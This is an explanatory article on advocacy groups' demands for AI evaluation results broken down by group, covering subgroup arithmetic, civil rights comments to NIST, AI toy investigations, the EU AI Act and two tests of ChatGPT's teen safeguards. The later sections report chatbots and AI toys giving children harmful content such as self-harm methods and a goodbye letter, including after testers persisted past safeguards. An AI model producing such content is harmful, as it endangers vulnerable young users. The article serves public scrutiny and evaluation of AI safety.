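# Demands by Interest Groups for AI Test Results on Their Own Members

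## What it means to report an AI system's results group by group

The National Federation of the Blind (2026), the largest organisation of blind people in the United States, demanded at its July convention that companies selling AI hiring tests have blind people try their platforms with screen readers before deploying them. It also called on employers to stop using any platform whose vendor cannot show that blind users have verified it.

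Many organisations, including civil rights coalitions, children's advocates and disability groups, now call for published results on how AI systems perform for, or behave towards, the people they represent. Some want rules that require developers to report results by group, while others would rather the groups ran the tests themselves. Critics think reporting results separately for each group does more harm than good.

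The technical name for reporting results group by group is *disaggregated evaluation*. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines it as an evaluation that assesses and reports a system's performance separately for different groups of people. A *subgroup* is a part of the affected population that shares a trait such as age, sex, race, disability, language or faith. Evaluators mostly use demographic traits, but *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021) notes that any set of groups can be used. A *constituency* is an organised body that speaks for a subgroup, though many subgroups have none. For example, blind job applicants are a subgroup and the Federation is a constituency.

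Developers publish their results mainly in a *system card*, which many call a model card, a document that accompanies a model and gives its test results and known limits. According to *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), people deciding whether to adopt a model commonly rely on these documents instead of running their own tests. Testing by the developer is *first-party evaluation*. Testing by anyone else, such as a university lab, newspaper or advocacy group, is *third-party evaluation*. Part of the Federation's complaint is that several vendors of hiring tests publish accessibility statements they write themselves, with no independent check.

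### How an average hides a group

A headline score is normally an average over everyone in the test, so it can hide poor results for a small group. Barocas and colleagues give a simple example in which a test set holds 90 cases from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A case right and every B case wrong has an accuracy of 90% overall and zero for group B.

The general version needs only a little algebra. Suppose a subgroup makes up a share *x* of the cases scored, and the system gets a fraction *S* of all cases right. Write *g* for the subgroup's own score and *r* for everyone else's. The overall score is the weighted average of the two:

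*S* = *x*·*g* + (1 − *x*)·*r*

Rearranged, that gives

*g* = [*S* − (1 − *x*)·*r*] / *x*

For a fixed *S*, the subgroup does worst when everyone else does best, and nobody can do better than a perfect score. Setting *r* = 1 gives the minimum:

*g*(min) = 1 − (1 − *S*)/*x*

If this comes out negative, the minimum is zero. 1 − *S* is the share of all cases that the system gets wrong, and in the worst case, all of those mistakes fall inside the subgroup.

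An overall score of 84% means 16 mistakes in every 100 cases. If all 16 fell in a subgroup with 47 of those cases, the system would be right on only 31 of the 47, a score of 66%. In a subgroup with only 14 cases, it could be wrong on every one. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) use these figures in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* to show how little an overall score guarantees women and Asian patients in tests of radiology software.

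Lowest score a subgroup may have, given the overall score:

| Overall score | Subgroup is 47% of cases | Subgroup is 14% of cases | Subgroup is 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 79% | 29% | 0% |
| 95% | 89% | 64% | 0% |
| 99% | 98% | 93% | 80% |

These figures are the lowest scores a subgroup could have, and real gaps are usually much smaller than they imply. But when a system scores 84% overall, a subgroup with 14% of the cases could score anything from 0% to 100%. The overall score guarantees a subgroup a score above zero only if the system's error rate is lower than *x*, the subgroup's share of the test, which may be far smaller than its share of the population. For a subgroup that makes up 5% of the test, the overall score would have to be 99.5% to guarantee a subgroup score of at least 90%.

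A group's average score can also hide a much lower score for some of its members. If a system scores 90% for women, and Black women are a fifth of the women tested, its score for Black women could be as low as 50%. Evaluators therefore also look at *intersectional subgroups*, which combine two or more traits. The best-known demonstration is Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, and all three had higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for women overall or for darker-skinned people overall.

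Mitchell, Wu and colleagues already asked for results by group in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), the proposal that gave model cards their name, which they presented at a conference in January 2019. They wanted every released model to come with a document of one or two pages, and their template has one entry for results by single traits and another for results by combinations of traits. To explain the second entry, they cited a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company hired women as secretaries and Black people for factory work, so it could not be discriminating against Black women. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men, so hiring figures by sex alone and by race alone would not have shown that Black women were left out of both jobs. Mitchell and colleagues offered their template as suggestions that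 developers could adapt, and nothing obliged a developer to fill in either entry.

### Four things a constituency may want to know

Constituencies use similar language for requests that call for quite different tests.

The request closest to the textbook definition is for figures on how well a system works for a constituency's members compared with other people. For example, Barocas and colleagues cite a Stanford study of five commercial speech recognition systems, from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, which found much higher word error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers. Such a difference is called a *performance disparity*. Civil rights groups ask for these figures when they request what NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) calls "disaggregated performance reporting by protected class". A protected class is a group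 defined by a trait on which the law forbids discrimination.

Children's advocates mostly ask whether a product is safe for children to use. In November a coalition of more than 155 child advocacy groups and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay about toys with chatbots inside. *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition* (Verghese, 2026) reports that the coalition wants no sales until independent testing shows that the toys are safe for children, counting psychological, developmental and privacy harms as well as physical ones. Comparing results between groups is of little use here, because a toy that tells a four-year-old where to find matches is unacceptable even if it would tell an adult the same thing. The coalition needs a standard that the toy must meet for children, and a test that uses children's ages and ways of talking. Even establishing the right age group may take some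 effort, since many of the listings had "for kids 3+" in the title and an age setting of 16 to 18. 5Rights Foundation's *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children* makes a wider request, that governments require companies to demonstrate safety before any system affecting children goes on the market.

A constituency may also care about how a system portrays its members or handles hostility towards them. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, ran more than 25,000 chats with six leading models to see how they respond to antisemitic and extremist content. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports sizeable differences between the models, as scored by human and AI evaluators. Such a test depends on the subject of the conversation, so the person typing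 need not be Jewish. A model could serve Jewish users as well as everyone else on all ordinary tasks and still do badly on it. Barocas and colleagues leave stereotyping and demeaning outputs out of their account of disaggregated evaluation because they treat them as a separate type of harm. Reuel and colleagues likewise put biased associations and unequal performance in separate categories.

A table of scores by group can easily leave out members who cannot use the service at all. A resolution by the National Federation of the Blind describes hiring tests that ask applicants to match photographs, read emotions from faces or react quickly with a mouse. Some vendors offer only extra time as an accommodation, which does not help a person who cannot see the task. An applicant who never gets through the test has no score to include in the group's average. Barocas and colleagues describe the same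 problem in face recognition, where a program must detect a face before it can identify the person. An evaluator who tests identification only on detected faces will miss everyone whose face the software failed to find.

So a developer that answers one of these questions may not have answered the others. Showing that a system is equally accurate for every group does not address a complaint about access, and a model that scores well on tests for antisemitic content may still understand Yiddish poorly.

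### The choices behind an evaluation

Even when everyone agrees on the question, "report by group" leaves the evaluator many choices to make. Barocas and colleagues list eleven, including the goal of the test, its timing, and whether it takes place in a laboratory or where people use the system. Five of them matter most to the argument between constituencies and developers.

Either the developer or an outsider can run the evaluation. Developers know how their systems fit together and can test each component separately before release. Outsiders usually have to treat the system as a black box, giving it inputs and observing the outputs, and some systems produce no output that the public can see. Outsiders also tend to test after release, when the harm may already have happened. But they are independent, which makes their results easier to believe, whether flattering or not, and they sometimes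 know things about the group that the development team doesn't.

The evaluator must also decide which groups to report and how to define them. Madaio and colleagues interviewed and ran workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. They found that the teams had trouble identifying the most relevant groups and that business pressures led them to prioritise customers over marginalised people. Definitions are also difficult. An evaluator of face recognition could sort people by race, a social category, or by skin tone, which an observer can measure. Race matters more to people's lives, but someone has to assign it. Asking people directly is the most respectful method, but it is often impossible. Official records can differ from how people see themselves, and guessing from appearance is unreliable and many people object to it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using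 labels that people have given themselves, or else stating clearly that the labels are an observer's perception. Some people would rather not appear in such a dataset at all, even if it has benefits, and it is unclear whether a constituency can consent on their behalf.

The choice of data can determine the result of a test. An evaluator can reuse an existing dataset, scrape a new one from the web, take records from the system in use, or recruit people and collect data from them. Reuse is cheapest, but existing datasets often include too few people from the smallest groups. When Buolamwini and Gebru examined two standard sets of face images, they found that darker-skinned women made up 7.4% of one and 4.4% of the other. A program tested on the second set could be wrong about every darker-skinned woman in it and still be 95% accurate overall. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own dataset from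 the parliamentary websites of three African and three European countries. Recruiting people allows an evaluator to ask about group membership, obtain consent and pay participants, but it costs far more, and the collection method can exclude some people. One study found that many disabled people could not record and upload the speech or video samples that would have improved systems for them.

Data can also mislead about the cause of a gap. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that face recognition software failed to match two pictures of the same person more often for Asian people than for Black or white people. NIST noted that this may be because the time between the two pictures differed between the groups. An evaluator can try to remove such effects by holding conditions constant, but doing so may hide a real gap. Poor lighting hurts face detection more for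 darker skin than for lighter skin, so a test in uniformly good light will miss that difference.

A single number rarely covers what matters. A face scanner on an office door can harm the employer by letting strangers in, or harm employees by keeping them out. An evaluation that counts only admitted strangers won't show that the scanner locks out one group of staff more than another. Presentation also matters. Barocas and colleagues imagine a system that wrongly rejects 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people. A report could accurately describe this as a gap of nine percentage points, as ten times the risk for non-binary people, or as success rates of 99% and 90%, which many readers would consider good for both groups. A percentage alone also doesn't show how much chance may have affected it, which is a serious problem when the group is small.

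The last decision is who sees the results. ProPublica, an American newsroom, published the findings, method, data and code from its evaluation of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Other researchers could then rerun the analysis and challenge its conclusions, and many did. Full openness is risky when the data describe real people, since others may use them to build the kind of system the evaluators were worried about. Buolamwini and Gebru restricted their face images to non-commercial research for this reason, which also prevented companies from using the images to check their own products. Development teams that evaluate their own systems often disclose nothing, and Barocas and colleagues suspect that this is why so few of the well-known disaggregated evaluations come from developers.

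## The case for requiring developers to publish results by group

Supporters of a legal requirement do not expect developers to start publishing these results on their own. Their argument has four premises:

1. An average score can hide a serious failure for one group.
2. Only the developer has the data and the access to look for such failures properly.
3. Buyers do not ask for results by group, so the market will not supply them.
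4. Without figures by group, nobody can enforce discrimination law against an AI system.

If all four premises are true, the people affected can get the figures only through law. The 2026 campaigns rely on different premises, and some ask for something other than published figures.

### Averages hide failures

Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but real gaps are usually much smaller than the worst case. A rule covering every system would therefore make many developers measure differences that turn out to be trivial. Supporters can answer that no one can know a gap is trivial without measuring it.

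Civil rights groups add that breaking down an existing test's results by group may not be enough, because the people who wrote most existing tests were not looking for discrimination. A language model could answer mortgage questions equally well for everyone and still recommend different neighbourhoods to Black and white buyers, a practice called steering. In the spring of 2026 a coalition put this argument to NIST.

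On 30 January, NIST released draft guidance, numbered AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, in which software gives a language model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance as voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems. The draft's three parts covered choosing what to measure, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It focused on what models can do, although NIST noted that many of the practices also suit other properties.

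The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations sent NIST a letter on 31 March, the last day for comments on its draft. They welcomed the effort to make evaluations more consistent but thought the draft gave too little help with testing for discrimination. Most of their requests concerned the choice of what to measure. NFHA had tried the draft on language models that recommend houses and concluded that the most important decisions came at that stage.

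The coalition wanted evaluators of high-stakes systems to run two kinds of test. A test for *disparate treatment* checks whether a model answers differently when only a protected trait in the input changes. For example, an evaluator might describe the same buyer twice and change only the buyer's race. A test for *disparate impact* checks for rules that appear neutral but burden one protected class more than others. If a model ignores race but ranks applicants by how long they have lived at one address, and this lowers the approval rate for one ethnic group, only the second test will find the gap. That test is harder for an outsider to run because it requires outcomes for many people and some record of each person's group.

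For systems used in housing, lending, criminal justice, employment, healthcare, child welfare and education, the signatories proposed a stricter tier of evaluation. It would include civil rights benchmarks, results by protected class, documented human oversight and mandatory monitoring after release. They also asked NIST to:

- class discriminatory output as a "worst-case behavior" that evaluators must assess wherever civil rights law applies
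- have evaluators document whether their chosen benchmarks can detect disparities at all
- support public benchmarks that look for steering and for patterns like redlining, the historical refusal of loans in Black neighbourhoods
- recommend what to do when an evaluation finds harm.

The letter named seven protected traits that new benchmarks should cover: race, colour, national origin, religion, sex, familial status and disability. These are the seven in the federal Fair Housing Act, as might be expected in a letter led by a housing organisation. The list omits age, although US law protects older people in employment and lending, two of the areas the coalition wanted to cover. However, the signatories presented the list as a minimum.

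Several other signatories represent particular communities: the Hispanic Federation, UnidosUS, Asian Americans Advancing Justice, the National Action Network, Welcoming America and the Feminist Majority Foundation. The Bazelon Center for Mental Health Law was the only disability organisation. Five others work on technology policy: the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Center for Digital Democracy, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and the Hispanic Tech & Telecommunications Partnerships. The rest were the National Consumer Law Center, Common Cause, the United Church of Christ Media Justice Ministry, Open MIC and the Investor Alliance for Human Rights.

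It is unclear whether NIST has taken up any of this. Its announcements up to December 2026 include no final version of the guidance, but the list is incomplete and also omits the January draft. Other signs are discouraging for the coalition. In slides from March, NIST (2026) says its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan include removing references to diversity and equity from its framework for managing AI risks. The centre that wrote the January draft has since been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a remit focused on national security, foreign AI systems and voluntary standards, and does not mention discrimination. In August NIST released another draft, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a method for organisations to build evaluations around their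 own objectives. Each organisation could therefore choose whether to include results by group.

Even if the signatories had got everything they asked for, the effect would have been limited, because voluntary guidance does not bind developers. They argued that the guidance still mattered because developers often optimise their models for whatever the evaluation frameworks measure. That is plausible, but it is an argument for better standards, and a developer who ignored those standards would still have nothing to publish.

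### Only the developer has the data and the access

Some discrimination results from decisions that only the developer can see. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), an American coalition of more than 240 organisations, gives the example of a hiring program whose training data labels applicants as "qualified" only when they resemble past hires, most of whom were white. Another program might use sound data but give too much weight to a skill that is useful but not essential. An outsider who tests either program may find that it rejects too many Black applicants, but will struggle to learn why.

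The dispute over AI toys shows how much outsiders can achieve on their own. In December 2025, US senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to six companies that sell toys with chatbots inside: Mattel, Little Learners Toys, Miko, Curio Interactive, FoloToy and Keyi Robot. They asked eight questions and wanted answers by 6 January. Three of the questions were about testing. The senators asked whether independent testers had checked the toys for harmful or manipulative conversations, and requested the results. They also asked how each company reviewed psychological, developmental and emotional risks before release, and what tests had confirmed that the toys' responses were safe for the ages in the marketing. The other five questions covered safeguards against sexual and violent content, features that press a child to keep talking, data collection, data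 sharing, and whether parents can switch off data collection and online functions.

The six companies could have answered the senators in private, so Fairplay (2026), a group that campaigns against marketing to children, joined the consumer group U.S. PIRG in asking them to publish whatever they sent and to be more open in future. In their letter, the groups complained that buyers learn little about which language model a toy uses, how the company tested it, what safeguards it has, or what happens to data collected during play. According to Fairplay's *100+ Experts and Organizations Urge Transparency from AI Toy Companies* (2026), 67 organisations and 42 individuals signed, including the psychologist Sherry Turkle and the paediatrician Jenny Radesky.

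None of the six companies appears to have published its answers. Miko did reply to the senators, and some of its reply is public because they quoted it in a second letter on 11 February (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026). In that letter, the senators compared several of Miko's answers with what testers had found. Miko had written that its robots recognise commands to stop. PIRG had found that a robot sometimes expressed disappointment when a user had to leave, even by physically shaking. Miko had also mentioned tools that let parents set time limits, but in PIRG's tests the limits applied only to a companion phone app and not to the robot. Miko had cited a safety certificate in its answer about children's privacy law, and the senators asked what testing the certifier had done. They also asked again which AI model the toys use.

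The senators' staff had meanwhile recorded the network traffic of a Miko 3 robot. They found that anyone could download the toy's side of thousands of conversations with children, going back to December. According to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, the company took the data offline after receiving the letter, and the senators also sent follow-up letters to FoloToy and Curio.

This episode counts against the premise as stated, because outsiders found the worst problems by buying toys and testing them. PIRG had already found toys that would discuss sexual kinks or tell a child where to find matches. R.J. Cross, a campaigner at PIRG, said the companies could easily have spotted many of these problems themselves before the toys went on sale. So a more defensible premise is that only the developer can test before release and knows which tests it has already run. The episode also suggests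 that publishing a company's own answers would not be enough, because Miko's answers looked reassuring until someone checked them against the product.

Developers may not have the data either. A company that sells hiring software may have no record of applicants' race, religion or disability, and many applicants would prefer to keep it that way. The Leadership Conference wants both bias audits and limits on how much personal data companies collect. These can conflict, because a company with less data about people has fewer ways to break down its results by group. A law can ease the conflict by allowing companies to use sensitive data only to test for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that EU amendments passed this summer widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

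### Buyers do not ask

The person an AI system harms is often not the person who bought it. Employers buy hiring tests and landlords buy tenant screening, while applicants have no say in the choice and may never learn the product's name. If the software rejects good applicants from one group, the employer loses little and may never notice. Buyers also tend to rely on the developer's own documents, as Reuel and colleagues found, so they see only the results the developer chose to include.

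Parents who buy AI toys, by contrast, are paying customers who care a great deal about the outcome. But they still cannot compare toys on safety if no company publishes its tests. Supporters of a requirement see this as a second way the market can fail.

But large buyers could demand results by group without a new law. The National Federation of the Blind wants something similar in hiring, and has called for employers to drop vendors that cannot prove blind users have tested their products. This suits disabled applicants better than a published table of scores, which would omit anyone unable to take the test. Governments are large buyers too, and NIST's centre has agreed to support AI evaluation during procurement by the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency.

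A group that puts pressure on buyers must win the argument again with each employer, retailer or agency, while a legal requirement settles it once. A requirement also helps groups that have no organisation to argue for them, provided that the law names those groups.

This premise has less evidence behind it than the others. None of the campaigns offers data on how often buyers ask for results by group. The Leadership Conference cites a survey by its own research centre and a polling firm, in which 75% of respondents supported making companies prove that AI systems used for jobs, loans and housing do not discriminate. But people can support such a law without ever raising the matter as customers.

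Children's organisations make the broadest version of the market argument. In July 2026 more than 100 organisations and experts, including Save the Children and Amnesty International, issued a joint statement for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments in Geneva. 5Rights Foundation, a children's digital rights charity, coordinated the statement. The charity's director, Leanda Barrington-Leach, said companies would keep producing unsafe systems as long as the market rewarded "speed, engagement and data extraction". The charity also pointed to a consultation of more than 1,100 children in 49 countries, who thought AI companies were most responsible for making AI safe. The children's biggest concern, named by 68%, was algorithms that spread fake information.

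CRIN's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children* sets out the coalition's ten recommendations in full. The most demanding, *precertification*, would require companies to show that a system affecting children is safe and respects their rights before putting it on the market. Companies would also have to assess the effects on children's rights and deal with any risks they find before release. Other recommendations would ban manipulative design, restrict the use of children's voices, images and school records for training, and give children and parents a way to obtain redress.

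Precertification goes further than a duty to publish, because a company that failed to make its case could not sell the product. But the coalition does not ask for published test results in its statement. Its recommendation on transparency covers only explaining terms of service in a way children can understand. The coalition warns that biased systems often do the most harm to girls, disabled children, LGBTQI+ children and children from minorities, but it does not ask for separate safety results for any of these groups.

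Governments and UN agencies responded at the meeting by launching the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence. It is separate from the groups behind the statement, and UN News' *New coalition puts children’s rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026) lists technology companies among its members. 5Rights Foundation's *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit* credits the foundation's own campaign for the launch. It also reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced an AI Child Safety Pledge, said no child should be "a guinea pig for unregulated AI", and compared AI with medicines and toys, which companies must test before selling them. A pledge is not legally binding, so precertification still depends on national laws.

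### Discrimination law needs figures

A rejected applicant knows only about their own rejection, but showing disparate impact requires comparing rates across groups, which an individual can rarely do. The Leadership Conference gives the example of AI systems that wrongly ended disabled people's public benefits. Someone who loses benefits this way can appeal, but cannot tell from a single letter whether the system makes the same mistake with other disabled people.

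The Leadership Conference and 29 other organisations made the legal argument on 16 July in a letter to the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a group preparing proposals for the party in the House of Representatives. The signatories included trade unions, the National Consumer Law Center, NFHA and the National Disability Rights Network. They asked for:

- mandatory bias testing, with independent audits for disparate impact in housing, employment, credit, education, insurance, healthcare and public benefits
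- a right for individuals to sue, alongside enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general
- a federal law confirming that developers and users of AI are liable for disparate impact
- no federal override of state AI laws.

The letter's signatories considered the point about liability urgent because, they wrote, the Trump administration is trying to abolish disparate impact claims. People harmed by an AI system would then have to show that somebody intended to discriminate, which the signatories called "nearly impossible to prove". Companies would also have what the signatories called a "perverse incentive" not to test their systems, since a company could hardly intend a gap it had never measured.

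That argument is sound, but keeping disparate impact liability would not entirely remove the incentive to avoid testing. If a company is liable for a gap whether or not it knew about it, its own test results can become evidence against it, and a cautious lawyer may advise against running the test. Liability therefore works best together with a duty to test. If disparate impact claims disappear, published figures will still inform buyers and journalists but will lose much of their use in court.

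Published results can give people a reason to investigate a developer. Critics can reply that enforcement does not require publication. Courts can order a company to hand over its data during a lawsuit, regulators can demand records, and the online lender Upstart let an outside monitor examine its model under an agreement with civil rights groups. These routes give investigators more detail than any public table would, but they depend on somebody already having a reason to look.

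The signatories ask for testing and audits, but not for publication of the results. They discuss transparency only in terms of people's ability to know when AI is making decisions about them. A law could meet every request in the letter even if only an auditor or regulator saw the results. The commission's power was also limited, because the Democrats were in the minority in the House and could only propose legislation.

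### What European law requires

The European Union already has a version of this requirement in law. Article 13 of its AI Act requires developers to supply instructions with high-risk systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and education, as well as some AI in regulated products. The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, how it performs for the specific people or groups on whom the developer intends it to be used.

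This rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed it. Leaseurope, a trade federation for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Even people who wanted lighter rules disagreed about the delay. In the commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendments mostly delayed the requirements without fixing this.

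Article 13 has the opposite fault for constituencies. It requires figures for a group only "where appropriate", so the developer decides, at least at first, whether to include them in the instructions, and the article lists no groups that must always appear. The instructions also go to the organisation that uses the system. An employer in Lyon would receive the figures for a hiring test, but Article 13 gives applicants and the associations that represent them no right to see those figures.

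Article 13 also does not cover most of the products in the American campaigns. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act treats general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini, separately and according to their capabilities. A company that builds one of these models into a hiring test will have to follow Article 13 from December 2027, but the article does not require the model's developer to report results by group just because millions of people use the model as a chatbot.

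## The case for groups testing AI systems themselves

An interest group can test an AI product without waiting for a law. Anyone can open a ChatGPT account, register it to a 13-year-old and record the answers. Supporters of this approach doubt that compulsory reporting would be enough, because a developer with ten results can publish only the flattering ones without lying. They want groups to write tests for the harms their members fear and publish ratings that a parent or school can understand. Buyers, courts and legislators can then act on those ratings.

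Another reason to prefer outsiders is that they already tend to cover bias and similar harms in more detail than developers do. Independent researchers, rather than the companies' product teams, also exposed the gaps in face-analysis software.

In the autumn of 2026, two advocacy groups tested ChatGPT's protections for teenagers within weeks of each other, so readers can check one test against the other.

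### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It consists of settings, filters and features that switch on for users aged 13 to 17, not a separate app. OpenAI promised alerts to parents about dangerous chats, a Study mode that gives hints instead of answers, and a chatbot that behaves less like a friend.

Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children's use of digital media, runs a Youth AI Safety Institute that rates AI products. The Institute had just finished testing ChatGPT on teen accounts when OpenAI made its announcement, so it repeated the same prompts after the launch. It used more than 4,000 prompts in all, about half in each round, and published its assessment in October.

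For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers opened free and paid accounts with stated ages from 13 to 17. They linked some of these to a parent's account, the only way a parent can receive alerts. They mostly kept the default settings, and ChatGPT never asked them to prove their age.

The largest set of questions concerned mental health. Before the testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 prompts and judged that 201 should lead ChatGPT to offer a crisis resource. Testers entered these prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after the launch.

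| Share of the 201 answers that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| referred the teen to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| did at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| encouraged the teen to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The Institute's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four crisis referrals, comes from the fourth row. Most of the teenagers who got no referral would still have received some useful advice, because 94% of all answers encouraged them to involve a trusted adult, which the Institute does not count as a referral. The fall from 77% to 74% is about six answers and could easily be chance.

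The drop in answers that name a hotline is more worrying. Their share fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, though it rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. The Institute warns that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not have caused these changes.

The sharpest dispute was over alerts to parents. After the launch, testers ran 450 prompts about many conditions on one linked account. The psychiatrists had marked 251 of them as warranting a crisis resource. The parent received two alerts, one about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating. A parent needs only one clear warning, so the small number of alerts matters less than the Institute's complaint that neither gave the time of the conversation. ChatGPT also sent no further alerts while the testers continued with the same topics.

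In a separate experiment, testers opened more than a dozen new free accounts and posed as four fictional teenagers in crisis. Their conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none triggered an alert. The Institute concluded that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive history in an account rather than on how serious a message is.

OpenAI told the Institute that alerts only start working about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. The Institute found that it had linked some of the accounts for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its interpretation but did not say how many accounts were in each group, although only the accounts linked for longer test the feature fairly.

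The dates of the two alerts also fit poorly with the Institute's conclusion. The alert about suicide or self-harm is dated 28 August, three days after the second round of testing began. The one about disordered eating is dated 11 September, the day after OpenAI switched on that type of alert.

The Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, the worst of its five grades. According to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, the overall grade is not an average, so good results in one area cannot offset failures in a life-or-death one. Any severe harm that is more than "unlikely" counts as an unacceptable risk.

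ChatGPT missed the Institute's 95% threshold for crisis detection on suicide and self-harm, on disordered eating, and on psychosis and mania. The Institute also graded it on eight principles, rating the risk "unacceptable" for keeping children safe and for putting people first, which includes keeping parents informed; "high" for effectiveness, human connection, data use and transparency; and "moderate" for fairness and trustworthiness. But ChatGPT also refused sexual and romantic role-play and generally did not provide methods of self-harm, which a parent would not know from the overall grade alone.

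Some of the disagreement is about what the product should do, which more testing cannot settle. With Study mode off, ChatGPT did the homework in all 80 runs, though it usually suggested turning Study mode on first. Teenagers could also easily leave Study mode during hours that a parent had set for it. OpenAI told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that this was deliberate, because education experts and teenagers had advised it to make the feature flexible.

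### A second test of the same protections

The other group was the Center for Countering Digital Harm (CCDH), a UK-based organisation. It recently changed its name from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, according to Nichols's *Why an international advocacy group is bringing its fight* (2026). On 23 November the group released *Safety Not Found*, which judged 41% of ChatGPT's answers to simulated children harmful. The figure rose to 82% when researchers tried to get around the safeguards. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), a summary of the group's press release, adds that ChatGPT wrote a goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old.

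Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a simple method. Researchers set up four free accounts for 13-year-olds, one each in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Canada, linked each to a parent's account and waited at least a day. In mid-October they asked every account the same 30 questions, ten each on eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm, and started a new conversation for each question. They judged 49 of the 120 answers harmful. They then persisted with the other 71, which eventually raised the number of tests with harmful answers to 98.

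The questions were deliberately difficult, so these percentages do not estimate how often ordinary teenagers receive a harmful answer. The 120 answers also came from only 30 questions, so one question that ChatGPT handles badly can count four times.

The test does help with the dispute over alerts. The parents in Britain and Ireland received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, which suggests that an account does not need weeks of history. OpenAI's explanation about linking therefore looks more plausible, but it cannot explain why the American and Canadian parents received nothing, since their accounts had also been linked for at least a day and researchers kept checking for at least five days after the tests. CCDH's own summary, that ChatGPT failed to alert parents in almost all cases, makes sense only as a count of conversations, because half of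 the parents received an alert.

The two groups' findings on harmful content seem to contradict each other. CCDH found that ChatGPT recommended ways to self-harm, while the Institute had found a few weeks earlier that it generally did not. The groups used different questions, accounts and scoring. The Institute's referral score depends on whether an answer directs the user to help. CCDH counted some answers as harmful even though they included crisis resources, because they also contained dangerous information. The same answer could therefore pass one group's test and fail the other's, and a parent comparing the two reports would have no way of knowing this.

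CCDH's results are also difficult to compare over time. In its *Fake Friend* test of August 2025, it judged 638 of 1,200 ChatGPT responses (53%) harmful, according to Education Week (2025). The later 41% is not evidence of improvement, because the two tests used different designs. CCDH made a fairer comparison when it sent the same 120 prompts to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that GPT-5 gave harmful answers more often.

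OpenAI said it was reviewing *Safety Not Found* but objected that CCDH does not apply its method consistently across AI products. That is a fair criticism of a study of one chatbot, since a parent who abandons ChatGPT might choose something worse. But CCDH has compared products on other subjects. In March 2026, it and CNN tested ten chatbots using accounts for 13-year-olds, and IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that eight helped plan violent attacks. The Anti-Defamation League's test on antisemitism covered six models, so readers could see which did better.

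### Language models as housing advisers

The National Fair Housing Alliance asked several language models to recommend houses and checked the recommendations for racial bias, including steering. Such bias rarely shows up in a single answer, so the tester must compare many.

NFHA therefore used software to score them, but the software missed two types of error that people found when they checked the raw data. The first was *hallucination*, where a model makes something up. The second was a failure in the prompt template, the standard text into which software inserts each buyer's details. If the software leaves out the buyer's race, for example, the model will treat every buyer alike, and the test will wrongly suggest that the model does not discriminate. NFHA concluded that evaluators in high-stakes areas should combine automated scoring with human review, attempts to provoke failures, and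 tests in real use.

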